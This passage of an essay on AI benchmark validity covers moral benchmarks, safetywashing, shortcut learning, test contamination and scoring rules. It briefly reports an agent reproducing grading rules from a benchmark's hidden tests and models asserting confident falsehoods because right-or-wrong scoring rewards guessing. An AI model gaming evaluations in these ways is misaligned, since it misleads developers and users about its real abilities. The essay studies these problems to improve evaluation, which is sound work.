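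The step about realism supports a weaker conclusion than "impossible". Realists hold that a claim like "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Emotivists hold that it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all such claims are false. If the emotivists or the error theorists are right, an ethics benchmark has no moral facts to measure. But LaCroix and Luccioni don't claim to show that realism is false. If realism is true and annotators are mostly right about everyday cases, a benchmark could measure something about ethics even though nobody could prove that it did.

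LaCroix and Luccioni also consider the objection that a moral benchmark may not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to distinguish pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras although unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. They accept that researchers could perhaps test a system against social conventions in a similar way. But conventions vary between groups, and they think that researchers who say "ethics" mean something more objective.

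This concession allows for a benchmark that measures conformity to a stated set of values. A hospital could write down its rules on confidentiality, have staff label cases according to them, and measure how often an AI assistant follows them. Most cases would have a correct answer whether or not moral realism is true, but the hospital would still have to defend the rules themselves. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics" because the word "values" makes people ask whose values they are.

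### The argument from rare situations

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that even if moral realism is true, no dataset can cover every situation, because the variety of situations is potentially unlimited. A system that people use often enough will encounter some that its dataset lacks, which engineers call the long-tail problem. The problem is more serious for a self-driving car, which can kill someone in an unfamiliar situation, than for a chess program, which can at worst lose the game.

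A test set can easily miss rare but disastrous errors. Suppose a system makes a disastrous choice in one situation out of 100,000. The ordinary common-sense test in ETHICS has 3,885 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the situations the system will face, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them revealed the problem. If the system made a million decisions a day, about ten of them would be disastrous.

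The argument is a strong reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee of safety. But it applies equally to tests of tumour detection, which can still provide useful evidence about common tumours. Rare situations limit what a moral benchmark can show, but they don't make it impossible to measure how a system handles ordinary ones.

### An audit of ETHICS

Even a benchmark for everyday cases can have poor examples and labels. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, randomly chose 100 ETHICS prompts from each of the three categories named after moral theories and labelled them again. They reported these rates for the most common problems:

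| Problem | Category | Share of the 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors disagreed with the label | Utilitarianism | 19% |
| The prompt needed more context | Utilitarianism | 17% |
| The prompt needed more context | Deontology | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer | Deontology | 18% |

The samples are small, so the rates are approximate. The 19%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%. It also measures only disagreement, and the auditors aren't necessarily right. Training in philosophy doesn't make someone an authority on what a typical American finds pleasant, though the auditors argue that theirs makes their labels more expert than the workers'. The disagreement is still a problem for ETHICS, because its examples are meant to be clear-cut.

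The deontology prompts that need no moral reasoning introduce what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, because a model can gain points on them by knowing which actions are physically impossible.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also argue that the categories don't test the theories they are named after. Many utilitarians don't think that pleasure is all that matters. Rule utilitarians care about rules too, but choose them by their consequences. People who aren't virtue ethicists can also recognise an honest character. The theories differ in which of these things they treat as fundamental, and the prompts don't test this. The utilitarian prompts are also only about how pleasant a scene is for one person, whereas utilitarians have to weigh one person's well-being against another's.

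Results that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020 show that a good score guaranteed little. The language model RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the ordinary utilitarian test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Yet it rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish about 1,000 stories that had split Reddit voters from clear-cut ones. Three models had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. These models are old and small, and current ones may do much better.

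### Judging the reasons as well as the answer

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also point out that one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. A single score might then describe only the viewpoint the test happened to bring out.

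Asking models to explain their decisions helps only if someone checks the explanations properly. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) reports a finding by Snoswell and colleagues that existing evaluations of such explanations usually rely on subjective ratings or superficial checks, and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) argued that most tests of moral reasoning use ready-made scenarios in which the morally relevant facts already stand out. It scored models on whether they could identify these facts, weigh them, connect them with moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when information was missing. When the scenarios hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at picking them out.

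*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models could identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts, and that even some smaller models did well when researchers elicited their answers better. Differences in elicitation may explain some of the conflict with Kilov and colleagues' results. If so, a low score on a moral test may reflect how researchers asked the question as much as the model's ability.

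Consistency is easier to measure than good judgement because it doesn't require an answer key. A researcher can reverse the order of two options and see whether the model still chooses the same one. But a model that always chose the crueller option would pass this test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore also measures whether models side with the narrator in 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, and whether they find the right moral for 709 fables paired with altered versions. It found that the training method it examined made models "decisive but pliable". People still have to decide which moral is right in the fable test.

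### Ruth Chang's objection to proxies for values

The philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of labels. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports the argument she gave in a talk in February 2025. People want AI systems to achieve evaluative ends, such as finding the best candidate for a job, but developers give the systems non-evaluative proxies, such as how closely a CV resembles those of current staff. Chang uses the term "values proxy" for the assumption that one can always achieve an evaluative end by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. She holds that no such proxy will work.

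A simple example makes her claim plausible. Good nurses usually answer a patient's bell quickly, so a hospital might use response time as a proxy for good nursing. But a good nurse won't leave a bleeding patient to answer another patient's bell. The hospital could add an exception for emergencies, but it would soon need another for a patient who rings every two minutes because he is lonely.

Non-evaluative proxies can still be improved a great deal within a narrow task. The software that chose patients for extra care, for example, became fairer once its target included illness as well as cost. Chang could accept this, since her claim is about wide ranges of circumstances. She proposes "small AI", in which separate systems would handle different kinds of moral or practical problem and mostly process facts about values directly.

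It isn't obvious what a fact about values would look like in a dataset. ETHICS labels some actions "wrong", which is an evaluative word, but the label records how workers voted, which is a non-evaluative fact. Chang would need to explain when a recorded judgement counts as information about a value and when it is only another proxy. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, has also objected that it is unclear which human values she means.

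Chang's other criticism concerns hard choices, such as whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher. She holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A model that gives each option a single number $u$ can't represent this, because one of the following must be true:

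$$u(a) > u(b), \qquad u(a) < u(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(a) = u(b)$$

Downes replies that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, but that doesn't answer the objection if the system finally combines them into one number. Models in the utilitarian part of ETHICS do this by giving each scene a number, and the researchers removed pairs on which workers substantially disagreed. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can commit themselves to one option. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project, led by Chang, to develop this approach. Some philosophers dispute that parity exists and explain hard choices as cases of vagueness or ignorance.

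### Tests of safety and bias

Developers more often report scores for "safety" or "bias" than for ethics in general. These words also cover many qualities, and a test named for one of them may measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable.

They first collected the scores of several dozen models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and exam questions. They arranged the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the direction along which the models differed most, called the first principal component or $PC_1$, and gave model $i$ the capability score

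$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Among chat models, this one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

Two tests of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference tests correlated with general ability about as closely as the ability tests did with each other. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "alignment" score and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

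A test whose scores correlate highly with capability may still be relevant to safety. More capable systems may really have fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, although they could also do more harm if misused. But a rising score on such a test is little evidence that any specific safety work succeeded, because the score would probably have risen anyway. A test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The figures cover models from 2024 and earlier. Many people would also call MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena tests of helpfulness, so the two results are little evidence about benchmarks for more specific dangers.

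Many tests of bias use pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, and check whether a model favours the stereotyped version. Blodgett and colleagues examined four such tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and found that the datasets often relied on unstated assumptions about stereotypes and left unclear what they measured. If a model rates a Norwegian as more likely to eat salmon than a Bolivian, it may have learned a fact about diets. Anyone who counts this as bias needs to explain what harm it does.

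Unclear definitions were still common in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly less than half had no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

A convenient measuring tool can become the definition of what it measures. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test that uses an automatic service called Perspective API to score the toxicity of a model's text. This has become an accepted standard for toxicity despite the service's known biases. If the service scores a harmless dialect as toxic, a model loses points for writing in it. Branford and Kraft note that the service is due to close, so developers who want to compare future models with past ones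 will need a replacement that scores text in the same way.

### Who chooses the values

Benchmark builders make moral choices before any annotator sees an example. For ETHICS, these included which theories and countries to use and which subjects to avoid, and the ETHICS paper acknowledges that the dataset would be better if it covered the values of more communities. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that choosing an ethical theory for a system means deciding which values deserve more influence. Many researchers leave this choice unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied on preferences instead.

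The builders are also an unrepresentative group. Branford and Kraft report a 2025 study of 20 question-answering datasets. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones, and several of the 20 had disproportionately many questions about men and about places in the West. Recruiting more varied annotators would help, but the builders would still decide which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

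In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we can judge a system's alignment only by asking whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He separates three ways a system can fail: its formal objective may not match what people want, people may be unable to see or check what it does, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Police software trained on past arrests can fail in all three ways, because arrests are a poor proxy for crime and the neighbourhoods the software affects most have the least chance to correct it.

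LaCroix leaves it to institutions to keep negotiating whose interests should win, but his questions identify who is missing from a benchmark. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that buyers may prefer a self-driving car that always protects its passengers. If a manufacturer took its benchmark's labels from a survey of its customers, without asking pedestrians, such a car could get a perfect score.

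## How models can fit a dataset without doing the task

A dataset can cover the right cases, with correct labels, and still let a model score well without doing the task. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more often on grass than on a beach. People usually photograph cows in fields, so a classifier can get most cow pictures right by responding to the grass. The grass is an example of what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't part of the task.

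Shortcuts come from the way people collect examples. Suppose that a shortcut gives the recorded label for a share $q$ of the training examples. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that relies on it has an empirical risk of

$$R_S[f] = 1 - q$$

If the shortcut gives the right label on 95% of training examples ($q = 0.95$), learning the task can improve accuracy by at most five percentage points over using the shortcut alone, and grass may be much easier to learn than the shape of a cow. When the test set comes from the same collection, the shortcut also works on about 95% of the test examples, so the test score doesn't reveal it. If $q$ is 1, no example in either set distinguishes the shortcut from the task, which is an extreme case of underspecification.

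### Withholding part of the input

One way to find shortcuts is to withhold information that the task requires and see how well a model does without it. Schlangen recounts that models that were never given the photographs soon did competitively on the first large dataset of questions about photographs, released in 2015. People are more likely to ask whether the elephant is asleep if the photograph shows an elephant, so the question alone reveals a good deal about the photograph. In 2017 a team that included two of the dataset's original builders made a version with fewer such clues.

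Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for sentence inference. The datasets' builders had given workers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write three new ones: one definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on words and pairs of words, to predict the label from the new sentence alone.

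| Test set | Accuracy without the premise | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The clues came from the workers' habits. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction says she is not taking money for them, and the neutral sentence says she is selling them to provide for her family. Across the datasets, words such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, while reasons and purposes pointed to a neutral label. In SNLI, "cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the premises described dogs.

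Some of these habits may have started with the instructions. SNLI's builders showed workers an example in which two dogs running through a field were described as "animals outdoors", and both of those words became strong clues to entailment. No single word was very common, so the classifier's accuracy came from many small patterns.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy examples, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three inference models that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore depended heavily on examples that a model could answer without the premise. But 72.7% is far better than guessing among three labels, so the model had learned more than the clues in the hypothesis alone.

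Inference datasets written by language models have the same problem as those written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only the hypothesis also did well on model-written datasets. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' writing contains similar patterns.

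When a model scores well without seeing the premise, that is evidence of a flaw in the dataset, but it doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores one of them. The dataset may still contain shortcuts if the score is low, because some shortcuts depend on both sentences.

### Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a shortcut that uses both the premise and the hypothesis. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. That assumption gives the wrong answer if the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge".

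MultiNLI's training data did little to discourage models from relying on the assumption. It held in 2,158 of the examples to which it applied and failed in 261, so a model that relied on it would be right on 89% of them. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the second sentence lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these without giving up the assumption, by also treating a dropped negation as a sign of contradiction.

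McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, in which the shortcut often gives the wrong answer. It covers the word-overlap assumption and two narrower versions of it. For each, they wrote five sentence templates in which the assumption holds and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that still made sense when the nouns were swapped, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence just for being implausible, like "the book read the student".

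The study tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. If the sentences had simply been too hard for the models, accuracy would have been closer to 50%, so accuracy near zero is strong evidence that the models were following the shortcut or something very like it.

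The result is weaker evidence about what BERT could do. When the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", its accuracy was 0%. But a different researcher had found that BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that much of the problem was the training data, which did too little to make BERT use what it had already learned. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the failures.

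Finding that a model uses a shortcut undermines its high score as evidence of an ability, but doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The model may have the ability and not use it on this task, or it may be able to learn it from better data. This distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the model as it is, because the shortcut will still cause errors.

### Exams written for people

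Developers often test large language models on exams written for people, such as school-leaving papers and medical licensing questions. Schlangen points out that people can pass some tests only by using the ability being tested, because they couldn't pick up the statistical patterns that a model can learn from its data.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this difference to make a general argument about exams. An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

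In their notation, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible haikus. An interpretation $f$ marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ satisfies

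$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In other words, nobody can answer every keystone question correctly and misunderstand the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If language models can have other interpretations, a model may answer every keystone question correctly while $f \neq f^*$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Russian story. A model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on another, but its score no longer supports conclusions about other uses of the concept.

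They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When classifying examples, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this as a rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.
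- When producing an example to order, they failed 40% of the time.
- When editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, they also failed 40% of the time.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then said they didn't rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and then classify their own output. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in under 2%.

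The weakest part of the argument is the choice of keystone. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the paper has no human baseline to show how often they do. Mancoridis and colleagues address this in part by simulating stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that these made only a modest difference. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but testing people on the same tasks would be more convincing. The post also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and it halves all of them, although according to the paper's table only the classification rates were doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise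 badly.

An exam can be useful evidence without being perfect, as long as people who understand the subject are much more likely to pass than people who don't. Suppose that 90% of students who understand a topic pass and only 5% of the others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands by 90 ÷ 5 = 18. If 90% of models that understand the topic pass, but so do 60% of the others, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Nobody knows the real figures for models, and we can't infer them from experience with students.

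The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different now, but there are signs that the problem hasn't disappeared. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 accepted some deliberately falsified definitions. They sometimes filled in a missing part of a definition instead of rejecting it. According to the paper, people would also find some of the changes hard to spot. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failing particular tasks would prove that a model lacks an ability only if abilities were all-or-nothing.

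### When the test is in the training data

A model can also do well because its training data included the test. This is called contamination, and it differs from a shortcut because the model may recall the answers to particular questions without learning any pattern that connects them. The test data are then no longer independent of the model, so the average test score no longer estimates performance on new questions.

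The simplest way for a model to fit a benchmark without doing the task is to train on the test questions. Builders publish a benchmark online, and developers later collect the page, along with billions of others, as training data. Developers try to remove test questions by searching for runs of words that match them, but this misses a lot. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which reworded test questions passed the filter, and training on them raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after developers delete the questions, including fragments of solutions, online discussions, and synthetic data or text generated by another model.

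*Benchmark Contamination* also applies the term to cases in which no test question leaked. A model's training data may include the source material for the questions, or news of an event the model is supposed to forecast. It may also include so many questions with the same structure that the model can answer a new one without the intended reasoning. This last case is hard to distinguish from a shortcut.

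Even a small amount of test material in the training data can have a large effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models on data containing known numbers of copies of a mathematics test. A single copy lowered a model's error below what the researchers estimated it could reach with unlimited computing power and clean data. More training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, so the exact amounts may not apply to them.

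### Rebuilding an arithmetic test

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, but they can write a new test like the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. The difference between a model's scores on the two tests has two parts:

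$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \text{inflation of the old score} + \text{extra difficulty of the new test}$$

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both tests. If anything, the new test, GSM1k, was slightly easier, so the comparison would understate how inflated scores on the old test are.

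Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly all Phi and Mistral models did at least somewhat worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time did about as well on both tests. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

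A model with an inflated score can also have real ability. Phi-2's score fell 6% on GSM1k, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

### Contamination in current models

Contamination has since become very uneven between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have learned from general text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it continue writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out a different question from the same test, with its answer.

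| Base model | GSM8K items leaked | Items leaked from HumanEval, a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% |

ERNIE reproduced a typing error from HumanEval. Such reproduction is much more direct evidence of leakage than a drop in scores, because the input did not contain the leaked questions. A low rate of reproduction is less conclusive, since a model may have trained on a question without being able to recite it.

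The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. This penalty is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. On GSM8K its score fell 74 points, from 91.2% to 17.2%. But the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it had recited and 86% of the others, so the true inflation could be much smaller, unless the model had also memorised problems that it didn't recite.

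AI agents show signs of contamination too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a report that the agent Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests. The report found this in 23.3% of the agent's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. In the paper's own similar check of the Pro version on 63 tasks, an automatic judge found such rules on nine tasks, compared with one for the predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

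Contamination may inflate scores without changing which model comes first. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has seen a test to a similar extent, all the scores rise together. But the models were from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and Xiao and Cheng also found that rankings change when contamination is unequal enough. The large differences among the four newer base models are a reason not to assume that old rankings still hold.

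### Remedies and their limits

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the examples a classifier can answer from one sentence alone, in order to remove shortcuts, can create new ones. If builders remove every contradiction containing the word "no", the remaining sentences with "no" will mostly be neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes sound examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

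Another remedy is the *contrast set*, a test example together with slightly altered versions that usually have different answers. The two sentences about the judge and the actor would form a small one. A model that relies on word overlap gives both the same answer, so it must get one wrong. Contrast sets can also expose memorisation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that after researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%.

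Altered tasks can also be harder, which could explain part of such a drop. Contrast sets cover only the changes that somebody thinks of making, and success on one change is weak evidence of success on another. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. On HANS cases of this kind, BERT correctly classified 49% of those that asked about the clause after a word like "if", but none of those that asked about the other clause.

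Rewording test questions keeps the task the same, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure memorisation directly, because rewording alone can lower accuracy. On one benchmark, it lowered clean models' accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Xiao and Cheng tested models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and subtracted the drop for a clean model. After this correction, training on the original test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 percentage points between original and reworded versions, while training only on a benchmark's legitimate training set produced almost none. The method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, but comparing accuracy on those questions with accuracy on newly written ones exposed them.

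New questions prevent models from answering by recalling the old ones, but making them equally difficult takes a lot of work. GSM1k kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems collected for it. Generating questions automatically takes less work. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply them. The models guessed the hidden parts much less often in newly generated questions than in questions from existing benchmarks. They still guessed some, and the paper suggests that the new questions may contain patterns of their own.

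Keeping questions private delays leaks, but the protection weakens over time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose builder had kept the questions and answers off the public web until its release, and it warns that such a benchmark may be partly contaminated within months. Even an unpublished test can leak while it is being used. To test companies' models, Zhang and colleagues had to send them the GSM1k problems over the internet and trust the companies not to train on them, so they kept back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because outside experts can't check it.

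## How the scoring rule defines success

Even a test with sound questions and correct answers can mislead through its metric. The imaginary newspaper graded its filter by accuracy, which charges the same price for every mistake. Suppose the editors now compare two filters on 1,000 comments, 50 of which the raters have marked as toxic:

| Filter | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments blocked | Accuracy |
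|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 97% |
| B | 5 | 45 | 95% |
| One that blocks nothing | 50 | 0 | 95% |

Filter B catches nine in ten toxic comments, yet it has the same accuracy as a filter that does nothing. The editors may value its work more highly than that. If they think that letting a toxic comment through is $r$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filters' mistakes cost

$$\text{A: } 25r + 5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 5r + 45$$

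A and B are equally good when $r = 2$, so editors who think a missed toxic comment is more than twice as bad as a wrongly blocked one should choose B. If they choose by accuracy, they set $r$ to 1, perhaps without noticing.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Accuracy also gives "I don't know" the same credit as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper argues that they persist partly because most benchmarks reward guessing.

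The argument takes only a line of algebra. Suppose that a model's best answer to a question has probability $p$ of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns 0. The expected scores are then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance, however small, of being right.

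The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, with "I don't know" still worth 0. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain when it doesn't.

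For example, two models might both be able to answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly without guessing. If one guessed at random on the other 400, it would get about 100 of them right, for a total of about 700 correct answers and 300 errors. The other model abstains on all 400.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per error | Guesser's expected score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 600 |
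| 0.25 | 1/3 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −200 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2,000 | 600 |

With no penalty, the model that made 300 false statements wins by 100 points. At a threshold of 0.75, it loses by 800, although neither model's answers have changed. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3, which is the value used here.)

Some school exams have penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for a blank, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Candidates read the rule in the instructions, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question too. A model that has narrowed a question down to two equally likely options is 50% confident in either, so it should answer at a threshold of 0.25 and abstain at 0.75. Stating the threshold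 lets the model choose correctly in both cases. If the penalty is secret, a model that often abstains will score higher under some penalties, and one that often guesses will score higher under others.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its guidelines may still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The paper therefore argues that adding another hallucination benchmark is unlikely to help much. A developer can stop a chatbot from starting every reply with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because the change hardly affects other scores, but a model that learns to admit ignorance loses points on every benchmark that grades answers as right or wrong.

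The proof describes a test-taker that maximises its score. It doesn't show how many of the falsehoods in real chatbots come from this incentive, and the paper's main evidence for that link is its survey of benchmarks. The paper also gives another cause, which operates before anyone grades the model. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no errors. The scoring rule can at most explain why later training hasn't removed such mistakes.

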